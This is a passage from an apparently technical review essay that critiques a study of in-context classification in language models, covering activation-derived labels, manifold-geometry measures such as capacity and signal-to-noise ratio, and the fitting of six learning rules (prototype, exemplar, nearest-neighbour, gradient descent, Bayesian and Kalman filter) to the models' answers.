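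The later experiment's prompt keeps this framing. It tells the model that it is "a human subject participating in a closed-loop neurofeedback experiment" and asks it to introspect on how the score reflects its neural activations. Every user message is just "Say something", which gives no hint about the axis. Every assistant message contains a dataset sentence and its score, so the model never writes the sentences that the prompt attributes to it.

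The task doesn't require introspection. The activations depend on the text, so the labels do too, and a quite different model could in principle learn them from the same prompt. Ji-An and colleagues do not claim that their method reveals abilities beyond ordinary in-context learning. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) argues that earlier positive results on control could be explained by superficial mechanisms. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) describes one such mechanism: a model can tell from the conversation which sentences raise or lower the score, and so choose suitable ones without access to its activations.

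A better test of introspection changes the model's activations without changing the text. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by inserting a different hidden state into the query, and finds a causal link between the model's internal state and its report. Xiong and colleagues do not change the activations. They also compute each sentence's score before they build the prompts. A sentence's activations depend on the sentences before it, so its label may not match the activations the model has when it reads the sentence in a long prompt. The simplest interpretation of their task is ordinary classification with unusual labels.

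### Accuracy depends on the axis

Accuracy rises with the number of demonstrations. It rises faster and gets substantially higher for the logistic-regression axis and components 1, 2, 4 and 8 than for components 32, 128 and 512, so familiar categories still seem to help. The pattern holds for the average over the eight models and for Qwen3 4B over the five datasets, and it is similar at all five target layers. Ji-An and colleagues had found much the same in Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy on the logistic-regression labels rose quickly, levelled off and stayed above accuracy on the component labels.

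The models clearly learn something from the demonstrations, since the average would be 50% if they ignored the labels. Xiong and colleagues also conclude that in-context learning works well only along directions that are already prominent in the model's representations. But labels from the weak axes might be hard for almost any learner, for two reasons.

An axis that accounts for little of the variance in the representations barely separates the classes. If the projections follow a bell curve, the averages of the two classes lie about 1.6 standard deviations apart along the axis, so the squared distance between them is about 2.55 times the variance along it. For a component with a tenth of the total variance, that squared distance is about 27% of the variance within a class. For a component with 0.02% of the total variance, it is only 0.05%. Any rule based on overall distances will struggle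 with the weaker component, because almost all the differences between sentences are irrelevant to the label.

Small disturbances can also change which side of a weak axis a sentence falls on. If the preceding sentences shift the projections by random amounts, with a standard deviation one tenth of the projections' standard deviation, about 3% of the sentences change sides. If the two standard deviations are equal, 25% do. A shift of a given size matters far more on component 512 than on component 1, because the projections on component 512 are much closer together. The last components also depend partly on which sentences happened to be sampled. Ji-An and colleagues fitted their axes to 600 sentences, which yield at most 599 components, so component 512 is near the end.

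The labels are still learnable despite these problems. Ji-An and colleagues trained a logistic regression directly on the activations that define the labels, and it predicted them far better than the language models did. This is a generous upper bound, because the classifier had full access to the activations at the target layer. A fairer ceiling would come from a learner that receives only the demonstrations in the prompt. The comparison of six learning rules in the same experiment provides this, among other things.

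### Capacity, radius, dimension and signal-to-noise ratio

To study representations, Xiong and colleagues take the final-layer vectors of the sentences at a given position in the prompt and divide them by label into two clouds of points, which researchers in this area call manifolds. They use four measures to describe how easily a linear classifier could tell the clouds apart.

Manifold capacity comes from a problem with many classes. In *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020) imagine P clouds in a space of N dimensions and assign each whole cloud to one of two sides at random. A hyperplane (a flat boundary) can almost always separate the two sides if P is less than αN, and almost never if P is greater, where α is the capacity. The capacity is 2 if every cloud is a single point, and it falls as the clouds become larger and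 more complicated.

Xiong and colleagues calculate the capacity α for each of their two clouds using random directions. For each direction g, they find the smallest change to g that puts the whole cloud on one side of the boundary perpendicular to the changed direction. The calculation also allows the boundary to shift. The average squared length of the change to g, over many random directions, is 1/α, so a high capacity means that a random boundary needs little correction.

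Radius and dimension describe the points that fix the position of the separating boundary, known as anchor points. The radius is how widely they spread relative to the distance between the clouds' centres, and the dimension is roughly the number of directions in which they spread. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, give an approximation for clouds that extend in many directions:

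capacity ≈ (1 + 1/radius²) / dimension.

Suppose the radius falls from 2.5 to 1.5 and the dimension from 80 to 40, roughly the range in the plots for the eight models. The formula then gives an increase in capacity from 0.015 to 0.036. Most of the increase comes from halving the dimension, which doubles the capacity, while the smaller radius raises it by only about a quarter. Capacity, radius and dimension are therefore not three independent pieces of evidence.

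The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) has a closer connection with prototypes, because it comes from a theory of the prototype rule. For two equally scattered clouds and one labelled example per class, it is

SNR = ½d² / √(1/D + overlap).

Here d² is the squared distance between the class averages divided by the variance within a class. D, another measure of dimension, is the effective number of directions in which a class varies. The overlap is large when the two classes vary in the same directions, or along the line between their averages. According to Li and colleagues, the error rate of the prototype rule is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds the SNR. Accuracy is therefore 50% at an SNR of 0, 62% at 0.3 and 84% at 1.

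Xiong and colleagues use the one-example version of this formula at every position, even after hundreds of demonstrations. This understates how well a prototype rule could do. For example, if two round clouds vary equally in the same 50 directions and d² = 0.1, the SNR with one example per class is 0.24, which corresponds to 59% accuracy. With 200 examples per class, the averages are much more precise, and the same theory gives 86%.

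In the results for the four measures, the strong axes are logistic regression and components 1 to 8, and the weak axes are components 32, 128 and 512.

| Measure | Change with more demonstrations, strong axes | Change with more demonstrations, weak axes | Correlation with accuracy, eight models | Correlation with accuracy, Qwen3 4B on five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Rises | Stays low | 0.83 | 0.52 |
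| Radius | Falls | Little change or a slight rise | −0.78 | −0.55 |
| Dimension | Falls | Little change or a slight rise | −0.87 | −0.58 |
| SNR | Rises sharply | Stays near zero | 0.71 | 0.34 |

The correlations are weaker across datasets than across models. A linear fit to capacity accounts for 69% of the variation in accuracy across models but only 27% across datasets. For SNR, the figures are 50% and 12%. SNR has the weakest correlation in both columns, which is a little surprising because it is the measure that directly predicts how well a prototype rule would do. This isn't strong evidence against the prototype description, because accuracy is not a linear function of SNR and the formula assumes one example per class.

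A lower dimension also raises capacity in one theory but, all else equal, makes learning from a few examples harder in the other. In the round-cloud example, going from 80 directions to 40 lowers the SNR from 0.30 to 0.21. If D falls along with the anchor-point dimension in the experiment, the rise in SNR must come from something else, such as class averages moving further apart relative to the spread within each class.

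A linear boundary can exist even when capacity is low. The 200 trials give each cloud about 100 points, and the vectors have more than a thousand coordinates. In so many dimensions, some hyperplane can almost always separate 200 points, whatever their labels. Cohen and colleagues show that a cloud of M points grouped at random has a capacity of 2/M, which is 0.02 for 100 points. The capacities in the plots for the eight models range from about 0.02 to about 0.06. The classes on the weak axes are therefore about as hard to separate as random groups, while capacity on the strong axes is perhaps three times that of random groups.

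### Does the reorganisation produce the answers?

Xiong and colleagues describe in-context learning as a selective reorganisation of representations and treat their geometric measures as an explanation of its success and failure, but the correlations only weakly support that explanation. Each data point is one combination of model, axis, target layer and number of demonstrations. Accuracy and capacity both rise with the number of demonstrations on the strong axes and stay low on the weak ones, so pooling the data points would give a high correlation even if neither influenced the other. The low capacity on weak axes is also partly built into the task, because labels from a weak axis split the data down the middle without following any of its main differences.

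The shared rise disappears when the demonstrations vary but their number stays fixed. Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Geometry of Prompting*, using a task that sorts sentences into five emotions. With five demonstrations, accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60%, depending on the examples. The capacity at the last token, where the model produces its answer, hardly changed. Even the worst prompts gave a higher capacity than an instruction without examples, although the instruction gave better accuracy. Good separation of the classes was therefore not enough to produce accurate answers.

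The choice of layer is a more basic problem. In a transformer, the last layer's output at one position is used only to predict the next token, and attention at later positions doesn't take it as input. The final-layer vectors of a sentence's words therefore cannot affect the label, which the model predicts several tokens later. At most, they reflect changes in earlier layers that do affect it. To explain the model's predictions, one would want to measure the geometry in those earlier layers, or at the position where the model predicts the label.

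The experiment also lacks a control for how much of the geometric change depends on the labels. A model might separate moral from immoral sentences more clearly after reading several hundred of them, even if the prompt labelled them at random. Kirsanov and colleagues found a similar effect, in which demonstrations increased the capacity of sentence representations in the early and middle layers, and it made little difference whether the labels were the correct words, the same words consistently swapped, or arbitrary letters. Demonstrations of a different task, such as classification by topic, also increased the capacity for classifying emotions, though by less. This suggests that much of the change comes from seeing similar sentences and a smaller part from the task.

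The swapped labels in Xiong and colleagues' experiment do not provide this control, because they contain the same information as the original labels. Random labels would provide it, as would measuring the clouds for component 1 while the prompt shows labels from component 2.

It is also unclear whether the sentence vectors include the label. Ji-An and colleagues average the activations over the sentence's tokens. The later paper averages over the "final assistant response", which in its prompt format contains both the sentence and its score. It excludes the tokens that mark the start and end of the message but does not mention excluding the score. If the average includes the score, the vectors of the two classes differ partly because one group contains a "0" and the other a "1".

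How much this would matter depends on how the analysis groups the swapped trials, which the paper also leaves open. There are two possibilities:

- If the clouds follow the labels in the prompt, each cloud contains sentences from both sides of the axis in roughly equal numbers. The sentences' own meaning then can't separate the clouds, so a rise in capacity would show that the vectors contain information about the label. A large leak would separate the clouds on every axis, and the low capacities on the weak axes count against that.
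- If the clouds follow the original side of the axis, half the sentences in each cloud have a "0" and half have a "1". A leak would then do little to separate them. But the rise in capacity could come simply from reading many similar sentences, as in the study by Kirsanov and colleagues.

The first possibility would make the geometric result much more interesting, because the vectors would then reflect what the model had learned about this particular labelling.

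### Representational change in other experiments

A model can also improve at a task without separating the classes any better. The gap between the logits of two labels is the dot product of the final vector with the difference between the labels' output vectors, so the model can answer accurately only if the classes differ along that direction. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) proves that the model's accuracy cannot exceed that of the best linear boundary, and that it reaches this limit when the best boundary lines up with the output vectors and no other word outscores the labels.

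The study measured both properties on six text classification datasets, mainly with Llama 2 70B. Eight demonstrations raised accuracy by about 80 percentage points over a prompt with none. The classes were almost equally separable in both cases, but their alignment with the output vectors improved. The study also tested the role of induction heads, which are attention heads that find earlier positions similar to the current one and copy what came next. Disabling the 10% of attention heads that behaved most like induction heads reduced accuracy from 81% to 2.5% but left separability largely intact. Disabling the same number of random heads left accuracy at 79%.

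An accuracy of 2.5% is far below chance, so the model must have been producing words that were not labels. Such failures cannot lower accuracy in Xiong and colleagues' experiment, because they compare only the logits of "0" and "1". Their labels are also unfamiliar, so the model has more to learn about where the boundary lies. Separability could therefore matter more there than in ordinary text classification.

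In other experiments, words stand for places on a hidden map. The model reads a random walk, where each word is a neighbour of the one before, and predicts valid next steps. *ICLR* (2025) reports that as the walk gets longer, the words' representations suddenly rearrange to match the map. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation of the predictions than the model building a map and working from it. If B followed A earlier in the walk, predicting B after A always gives a valid step. Disabling the attention heads that implement this rule substantially reduces performance.

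In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use such a map for anything else. They tested four models, including three that Xiong and colleagues also used (Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters). The models reliably continued the walk with a valid word when it was part of their own response. They often failed when the walk was in the user's message and they had to answer a few tokens later, although their representations matched the map at least as well in that case.

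In a second task, the prompt showed a walk and then about ten examples of a rule such as "move two steps down". The models did best on a 4-by-4 grid, where they reached about 40% accuracy. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues call the representations largely inert, meaning that researchers can read the map from them but the model does not use it for the task.

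The kind of task matters too. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how straight a path the representations of successive tokens follow in Gemma 2 27B. On random walks, the paths became straighter with more context, and straightness correlated at 0.87 with the model's preference for valid steps over invalid ones. But this figure comes from only five context lengths, and almost any two quantities that rise steadily over five points will correlate strongly. In tasks with question-and-answer examples, which are closer to in-context classification, changes in straightness did not track the model's ability to solve the task.

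Interventions give more direct evidence, some of which supports a causal role for representations. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks from two maps and copied activations from one run of the model into another. Copying late-layer activations transferred the preference for one map almost completely. Adding a vector for the difference between the maps also moved the predictions in the intended direction, while control vectors of the same length, or built from shuffled labels, did not. They conclude that the model infers the structure of the map and copies earlier steps at the same time.

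Researchers could run a similar experiment with the labels of Xiong and colleagues by shifting a query's vectors towards the average of the other class and checking whether the predicted score changes. The shift would have to be in a layer early enough to affect later positions. Shifts of the same size in random directions would be the control.

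## Six learning rules fitted to the models' answers

Xiong and colleagues also looked for the rule behind the models' answers. They gave six simple learners the same sentences and labels that the language models had received, and measured how often each learner's answer matched the model's. The prototype rule matched most often. They infer that in this setting a language model compresses the demonstrations into a coarse summary of each class.

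The comparison is decent evidence that the models use many demonstrations instead of copying the closest one. It is much weaker evidence that they summarize each class, because the other learning rules may fit the models' answers less well for reasons unrelated to what those rules store.

### The six learners

Each learner uses one final-layer vector per sentence. Xiong and colleagues subtract the mean vector over all sequences and positions. They then rescale each vector so that its squared length is d, the number of coordinates, and divide all squared distances by d. This gives the same distances as scaling every vector to length 1. The squared distance δ between two sentences then depends only on the angle between their vectors. It is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 2 if they are at right angles and 4 if they are opposite.

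Each learner goes through the prompt in order. At each sentence, it computes scores for "0" and "1" from the earlier sentences and labels. It then receives the correct label, whatever the language model answered, and updates.

Three of the learners are the prototype, exemplar and 1-NN rules from the first section. In the same notation, their scores for class c are:

- prototype: −δ(q, m(c))
- exemplar: log S(c), with S(c) = Σ exp(−δ(q, xᵢ))
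- 1-NN: minus the smallest δ(q, xᵢ) among the examples of the class

These scores need at least one example of each class, so the fitting skips positions before both labels have appeared. None of the three has settings to adjust.

The online gradient descent learner is a linear classifier with the score w(c)·z + b(c). Here z is the sentence's vector with squared length d. After each label, the learner updates its weights by

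w(c) ← (1 − λ)w(c) + η(y(c) − p(c))z.

This rule applies the gradient correction from the first section to one example at a time and adds a number λ that makes old weights fade. The constant b(c) changes by η(y(c) − p(c)). Xiong and colleagues tried step sizes η of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, each with λ at 0 and at 0.1.

The Bayesian class-mean learner assumes that each class has a hidden centre, with examples scattered around it with variance σ² in every coordinate. Before seeing any examples, it expects the centre to be near the origin, with variance τ². After n(c) examples, its estimate of the centre is

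n(c) / (n(c) + σ²/τ²) × m(c).

This is the prototype, pulled towards the origin. With σ² = 1 and τ² = 0.1, the estimate after five examples is a third of the way from the origin to their average, and after 200 examples it is 95% of the way. The learner's remaining uncertainty about the centre is v(c) = σ² / (n(c) + σ²/τ²), and its score is

−δ(q, estimate) / (2(σ² + v(c))) − ½ log(σ² + v(c)) + log((n(c) + 1)/(n + 2)),

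with n the total number of examples. The last term favours the label that has appeared more often. Xiong and colleagues tried six combinations of σ² and τ², along with a version that allows for more outliers, and found very similar fits.

The Kalman filter is a method that engineers use to track a changing quantity through noisy measurements. Here it tracks the weights of a linear classifier that aims for +1 on the correct class and −1 on the other. A matrix P records how uncertain the learner still is about the weights in each direction. With u(c) as the target, each update is

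k = Pz / (σ² + z·Pz)

w(c) ← w(c) + k(u(c) − w(c)·z)

P ← P − k(Pz)ᵀ.

The learner makes large corrections in directions that have been rare in the inputs so far and small ones in common directions. For example, suppose the input is always the single number 1, and both P and σ² start at 1. The factor k is 1/2 for the first example, 1/3 for the second and 1/4 for the third. Xiong and colleagues tried two starting values for P and two for σ², and again found small differences.

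### Fitting the scores and reading the result

The learners' scores and the model's logits are on different scales. For each learner and each task, Xiong and colleagues therefore fit one number β, the inverse temperature, that multiplies the learner's scores. Let D be the gap between the learner's two scores for a sentence, and G the gap between the model's two logits. The best β minimises Σ(G − βD)², which gives

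β = ΣDG / ΣD².

Rescaling by a positive β changes a learner's confidence but not the label it predicts. For example, if the learner's gaps on three sentences are 1, −1 and 2, and the model's are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.8, then β = 2/6. The rescaled gaps are 0.33, −0.33 and 0.67, so the learner and the model still predict different labels for the second sentence. The formula has no constant term, so it cannot describe a model that is biased towards "1" regardless of the sentence.

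For learners with several settings, the researchers kept the setting that fitted best. This favours the more adjustable learners. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* gives the extreme case of a model with one parameter per choice, which would fit perfectly and explain nothing. The risk is small here because each task supplies up to 100,000 answers, and the prototype rule fitted best even though it had no settings to choose from.

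It had the best fit when averaged over the eight models, and also for Qwen3 4B when averaged over the five datasets. The values appear only in a figure, whose vertical axis runs from 0.5, the score for guessing, to 0.7. Even the best learner therefore disagrees with the models on roughly three answers in ten, or more. Xiong and colleagues call the models' behaviour "well described" by a prototype-like algorithm, which seems generous.

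It is also not entirely clear what the figure measures. The paper's appendix gives "agreement after temperature scaling" as an example, which most naturally means the share of sentences on which learner and model choose the same label. If the figure instead compares probabilities, low values are less damaging. For example, a learner and a model that both gave the same label a probability of 60% would always choose the same label, but their expected agreement would be only 52%.

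The fit may also be better on some tasks than the averages suggest. The averages include components 32, 128 and 512, on which the models barely learn, so their answers may be close to unpredictable. If the fit were 50% on these three axes and 65% on average over all eight, it would be 74% on the other five. It could be lower than that, since a learner can reproduce a model's mistakes even where the model performs at chance. Separate results for each axis would show whether the fit is better on some tasks.

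### Better classifiers that describe the model worse

The more flexible linear learners reached higher task accuracy from the same vectors, although they predicted the models' answers less well. Xiong and colleagues interpret this to mean that the representations contain more useful information than in-context learning can use. They suggest training or steering models towards update rules that use the representations better.

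The two rankings can differ because a learner's descriptive fit improves when it makes the same mistakes as the model. More accurate learners still have an advantage in fit when their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. For example, if a language model is right 70% of the time, such a learner with 85% accuracy would agree with it on 64% of sentences, and one with 70% accuracy would agree on 58%.

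If the less accurate learner agreed with the model on 65% of sentences, it would have to repeat about 42% of the model's mistakes, against the 30% expected by chance. The more accurate learner could reach the same 65% by repeating only 17% of them, against an expected 15%. So if a less accurate rule fits the model's answers slightly better than a more accurate one, the result is more impressive than the small difference suggests. It still doesn't show that the rule and the model use the same method, because some sentences may be hard for almost any learner.

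Some of the gap in accuracy probably comes from averaging itself. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026) compares nearest-average classification with a support vector machine, a linear classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin. Both used the same vectors, with 90% of the data for training and the rest for testing. Nearest-average accuracy was about 6 percentage points lower in language models that read from left to right, and about 12 points lower in models that read in both directions. We can therefore expect a trained linear classifier to beat averages on a language model's vectors, whether or not the model does any in-context learning.

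Another possible explanation is that the learners had access to the correct answer. The paper leaves unclear whether a sentence's vector includes the score that follows it. If it does, the query's vector contains a trace of its correct label, which the language model had not yet seen when it answered. A flexible linear learner could use this trace to become very accurate without describing the model any better, which is the pattern Xiong and colleagues report. High accuracy on component 512 would be a warning sign, and recomputing the vectors without the score would remove the doubt.

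Even without a leak, the gap doesn't directly measure information that the model failed to use. The model doesn't predict the score from the final-layer vectors that the learners use, and it may never have had the information in a usable form at an earlier layer.

### An exemplar rule with one width

Xiong and colleagues fixed the exemplar rule's kernel width at h = 1, on the grounds that the temperature fit absorbs a global rescaling. The fit can absorb a rescaling of the final score, but not a change in kernel width. Multiplying log S(c) by β raises S(c) to the power β, and a positive power cannot change which sum is larger. Changing the width rescales each distance inside the sum, which can change which sum is larger. In the six-point example from the first section, the narrow kernel gave sums of 0.53 for A and 0.04 for B. A wide enough kernel puts B ahead, which no positive β can do.

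Psychologists treat these as two separate parameters. *On the Interaction Between Exemplar-Based Concepts and a Response Scaling Process* (Navarro, 2006) analyses an exemplar model with one parameter for how steeply similarity falls with distance and an exponent γ applied to the summed similarity. One interpretation of γ is that a person recalls stored examples one at a time, recalling similar ones more often, and answers when one category is ahead by γ examples. If each recalled example has a 60% chance of favouring A, the person answers A 60% of the time with γ = 1 and 77% with γ = 3.

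In the fit to language models, β plays the role of γ, and nothing adjusts the steepness. *Prototype or Exemplar Representations in the 5/5 Category Learning Task* fits both γ and the steepness to people's answers, which is more usual in psychology. In *Does response scaling cause the generalized context model to mimic a prototype model?*, Myung, Pitt and Navarro found that γ makes an exemplar model more flexible but does not necessarily let it imitate a prototype model. They also found that the two kinds of model are easy to tell apart with methods that account for a model's complexity. Comparing the prototype rule with a fairer exemplar rule, one that has both parameters, would therefore still be meaningful.

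The fixed width is very large for these vectors. Suppose the example most similar to the query is at δ = 0.8 and all the others are at δ = 2. With h = 1, the close example counts as much as 3.3 of the others, so it makes little difference among 200 examples in its class. With h = 0.2, it would count as much as 403 of them and could outweigh all the others combined. A width of 0.2 is plausible for a transformer, since the softmax layer that Dragutinović and colleagues trained had a width of about 0.18, though in only three dimensions.

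The comparison therefore includes an exemplar rule that treats most examples nearly alike and a 1-NN rule that uses only the closest example of each class. It omits exemplar rules with intermediate widths, which differ most interestingly from both prototypes and nearest neighbours.

### Class counts may explain two of the defeats

With such a wide kernel, the exemplar rule should behave much like the prototype rule. By the expansion derived earlier, the gap between its two scores on vectors of length 1 is approximately

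2q·(m(1) − m(0)) + log(n(1)/n(0)),

plus a small term for the variance of the distances. The prototype rule's gap has the same first term but no logarithm. It subtracts the difference between the squared lengths of the two prototypes, which should be small when the classes are of similar size.

The logarithm can be large enough to matter. With 100 demonstrations, a split of 55 to 45 is ordinary, and it shifts the exemplar rule's gap by 0.20 towards the more common label. If the squared distance between the prototypes is 0.1, a sentence is on average only 0.1 closer to its own class's prototype than to the other, so the accidental imbalance would have twice the influence of the average difference in distance. The effect should be smaller on strong axes after several hundred demonstrations, when the prototypes are probably further apart and the split is usually closer to even.

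The exemplar rule may have fitted worse because the language models favour the more common label less than the rule predicts, rather than because they average their examples. Dividing each class's summed similarity by its number of examples would remove this effect of class size. If the exemplar rule then fitted as well as the prototype rule, these data would give no reason to prefer class averages to stored examples.

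The Bayesian learner has the same problem, and its scoring makes the problem worse. Its estimates of the centres are shrunken prototypes, and after 50 examples per class the shrinkage and uncertainty hardly affect which class it chooses. The main remaining difference is its preference for the more common label. In the same example, a 55 to 45 split between the labels shifts the gap by about 0.20, while the average difference in distance contributes only 0.05 to 0.10, depending on σ².

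A standard Bayesian calculation would give class frequency much less influence. It adds up the evidence from all d coordinates, and in a model with 2,500 coordinates that total would be several hundred times stronger than the effect of the class imbalance. Xiong and colleagues divide the evidence from distance by d, but not the evidence from class frequency. They may have wanted to avoid overconfident predictions, since the coordinates are not independent, but β could have reduced the confidence without changing the relative weight of distance and class frequency.

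With the standard weighting, the Bayesian learner would give almost the same labels as the prototype rule once it had seen enough examples. Its worse fit is therefore little evidence against the idea that language models perform Bayesian updating. It may only mean that the models give class frequency less weight than this score does.

### Linear learners that change their minds too quickly

The settings for online gradient descent are also less varied than they look, because the steps are all very large for vectors of this length. Suppose a model has d = 2,500, the weights start at zero, and the step is the smallest one, 0.1. After a single labelled sentence, the learner's gap for that sentence is 250. Its gap for a new sentence whose vector has a cosine of 0.1 with the first is 25, which means near certainty.

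The learner is therefore almost always certain of its answer. When it is right, its error is close to 0 and the weights barely change, but when it is wrong, its error is close to 1 and it adds or subtracts nearly the whole step. This is essentially the perceptron, an algorithm from the 1950s that changes its weights only after a mistake. If the weights don't fade, a larger step only makes all the scores larger, and β cancels this, so the three step sizes give roughly the same learner. With λ = 0.1, an example's influence halves about every seven sentences, so the learner depends mostly on the last twenty or so.

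Neither version resembles a single gradient step from zero on all the demonstrations, which gives every example equal weight. Steps of about 0.0001 or less would keep the learner's predictions uncertain for longer, so its weights would stay close to a difference between class sums. A learner with such small steps would probably match the models much better, because it nearly reproduces the prototype rule.

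The Kalman filter has a similar problem. Its weights here are those of ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The penalty strength is σ² divided by the starting value of P, so the four combinations give only three different penalties (0.1, 1 and 10). All three are tiny compared with a squared length of 2,500. There are also fewer sentences than coordinates, so the learner can fit almost every past label nearly exactly, even when the labels follow no pattern it could use for new sentences. With a very strong penalty, its weights would become proportional to the difference between the class sums, like the weights after one gradient step.

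Both kinds of linear learner thus come close to the prototype rule at settings the researchers did not try. The poor fit of the versions they did try suggests that language models learn more cautiously than a perceptron or a nearly unpenalised least-squares fit, but it is not evidence against gradient descent or least squares in general. Testing those would require step sizes and penalties spread over several orders of magnitude.

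### Vectors that already reflect the labels

All six learners use vectors from inside a prompt full of labels, so their fits may describe only the last part of the model's computation (see the first section).

One way to check this is to run the learners instead on vectors computed from each sentence alone, without demonstrations, so that they have to learn the labelling themselves. If the prototype rule still fitted best, it would more plausibly describe the whole process from prompt to answer. If its advantage disappeared, it would probably describe only that last part.

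*From Compression to Expression* finds that early layers build compact representations of the task from the demonstrations, and later layers use them to produce the answer. This gives some support to the idea that models compress their examples, but it suggests that the final layer is a poor place to look for the summaries. A compact representation could be a pair of class averages, but it could also be a direction that separates the classes, or something closer to a rule such as "sentences about money get a 1".

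Good fits to human answers have misled psychologists in a similar way. *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) shows that models using only stored examples can mimic learning that starts from abstractions. In *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory*, Hutchinson, Little and Osth (2026) work through one case, responding to an experiment by Devraj and colleagues in which people sorted 14 nonsense words into two categories. Each category had one exception, a word that looked more like the words in the other category. When words returned less and less often, the exemplar model gradually lost its advantage over the prototype model, and Devraj and colleagues inferred that people were relying more on prototypes.

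Hutchinson and colleagues simulated people who used only stored examples, which faded with time. An example last seen ten trials ago had a fifth of the weight of one seen one trial ago. When they fitted the ordinary prototype and exemplar models to the simulated answers, they found the same apparent shift towards prototypes, although the simulated people never used a prototype. The shift came largely from the exceptions. A prototype model always misclassifies them, so the exemplar model's advantage depends on how often people get them right, and this advantage shrank as the simulated people forgot them.

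Fading memory matters for the language models too, because their answers may depend more on recent demonstrations than on old ones. Of the six learners, only the version of gradient descent with fading weights forgets, and it has just one rate of forgetting. A prototype could forget as well, through the update

m(c) ← m(c) + a(x − m(c))

with a constant a in place of 1/n(c). With a = 0.05, an example's influence halves after 13 or 14 further examples of its class. This version could be especially useful if the vectors drift as the prompt gets longer, because subtracting a single mean for all positions does not remove the drift. If both prototypes and stored examples could forget at a fitted rate, a preference for recent items would no longer count for or against either of them.

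### What the comparison does support

Some conclusions hold despite these objections. The models' answers do not look like the output of a 1-NN rule applied to final-layer vectors, or of the two fast-changing linear learners. They fit better with a rule that draws on many demonstrations and changes slowly. The result covers models from three families and, for one of them, several kinds of text, so it is unlikely to be specific to a single model or dataset.

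Xiong and colleagues write that the prototype description may be incomplete or specific to their tasks. They point out that their tasks have two classes separated by a flat boundary, and that more complicated categories may need more than prototype-like summaries. A model gains little from storing individual examples when the boundary is flat, so it could use averages on these tasks and stored examples on a task with many exceptions.

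### How far below perfect the fit really is

A fit below 70% might mean that the prototype rule is a poor description, or that no simple rule could do much better. The study cannot distinguish these cases because it has no noise ceiling, an estimate of the best fit that any rule of a given kind could achieve. For people, the ceiling usually depends on how consistently they answer the same question. A language model's logits are the same, apart from tiny numerical differences, each time it reads the same prompt, so its ceiling has to be estimated from how consistently it answers when the prompt is changed in ways that a simple rule would ignore or treat symmetrically.

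The swapped prompts give a rough upper limit on how well any of the six learners can fit the language model's answers, without new experiments. If the vectors stay the same, swapping every 0 and 1 in the prompt reverses every learner's answer. So when the model gives the same answer for a sentence in both versions, each learner matches it in one version and misses it in the other. If the model reverses its answer on a fraction f of sentences, no learner's average fit across both versions can exceed (1 + f)/2.

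A fit of 68% would be excellent if f = 0.4, where the ceiling is 70%, but would leave most of the model's behaviour unexplained if f = 0.9, where the ceiling is 95%. The estimate is approximate because changing the labels also changes the vectors somewhat. Reordering the demonstrations would give another estimate and might show how much of the misfit comes from their order.

It is also useful to have a floor, which is how well a model would fit by chance. *From cognitive abstraction to adaptive behavior* estimates this by shuffling each participant's answers 10,000 times and refitting both a prototype and an exemplar model. The same procedure would suit the language models, particularly because β can be negative. A negative β reverses a learner's answers, which can turn a fit slightly worse than chance into one slightly better than chance. With so many answers per task, though, the floor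 is probably close to 50%, and the ceiling would be much more informative.

Even a good absolute fit would not identify the rule unless the method can tell the rules apart. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, which shares an author, Robert Wilson, with the study of language models, recommends a test called model recovery. The researcher generates artificial answers from each candidate rule, fits all the candidates to them, and counts how often the rule that generated the answers fits best. The paper gives an example with five models of a gambling task. The simplest model always fit best when it had generated the data, but it often fit best on data from other models too. When it fit best, there was therefore only a 54% chance that it had generated the data.

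Xiong and colleagues do not report such a test. One could run it on their sentence vectors, adding enough noise to each learner's answers that the rules fit them only as well as they fit the language models' answers. The test should include the exemplar rule with several widths, including narrow ones, and with and without the effect of class counts. If the prototype rule often fit the answers from some of these versions best, its best fit to the real data would be weak evidence for it.

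Scoring the rules only on sentences where they disagree would also help. Suppose the prototype rule fits 66% of a model's answers, a rival fits 64%, and the two rules disagree on 10% of the sentences. The model's answers must then match the prototype rule on 60% of the disputed sentences. In general, the difference in fit equals the share of sentences that are disputed times (2p − 1), where p is the share of disputed sentences on which the model's answers match the better-fitting rule. The same two-point difference would be much more striking if the rules disagreed on only 2% of sentences, because the model's answers would have to match the prototype rule on all of them.

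## Language models against nearest neighbours and logistic regression on ordinary text tasks

Most people use in-context classification for familiar tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic, rather than for labels taken from activations. In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu compare three language models with nearest neighbours and logistic regression on six such tasks. The language models mostly agree with these classifiers on news topics, but much less on the other tasks. One reason is that a language model has already learned what a word like "positive" means, while a classifier built only from the demonstrations has not.

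### The same examples for every classifier

For each test item, Narnoli and Surdeanu retrieved the 1, 10, 20 or 30 most similar texts from the training data. They measured similarity with Sentence-BERT, a separate network that turns sentences into vectors. The researchers put the retrieved texts and their labels in the prompts of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat, and used them as the only training data for the two classifiers.

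One classifier is k-nearest neighbours (kNN), with k set to the number of retrieved examples. All of them vote, so kNN predicts the most common label in the prompt. If six of ten examples have the label "Sports", it predicts "Sports". The query affects the prediction only by determining which examples the search returns. A version that weights examples by their similarity to the query had almost the same accuracy.

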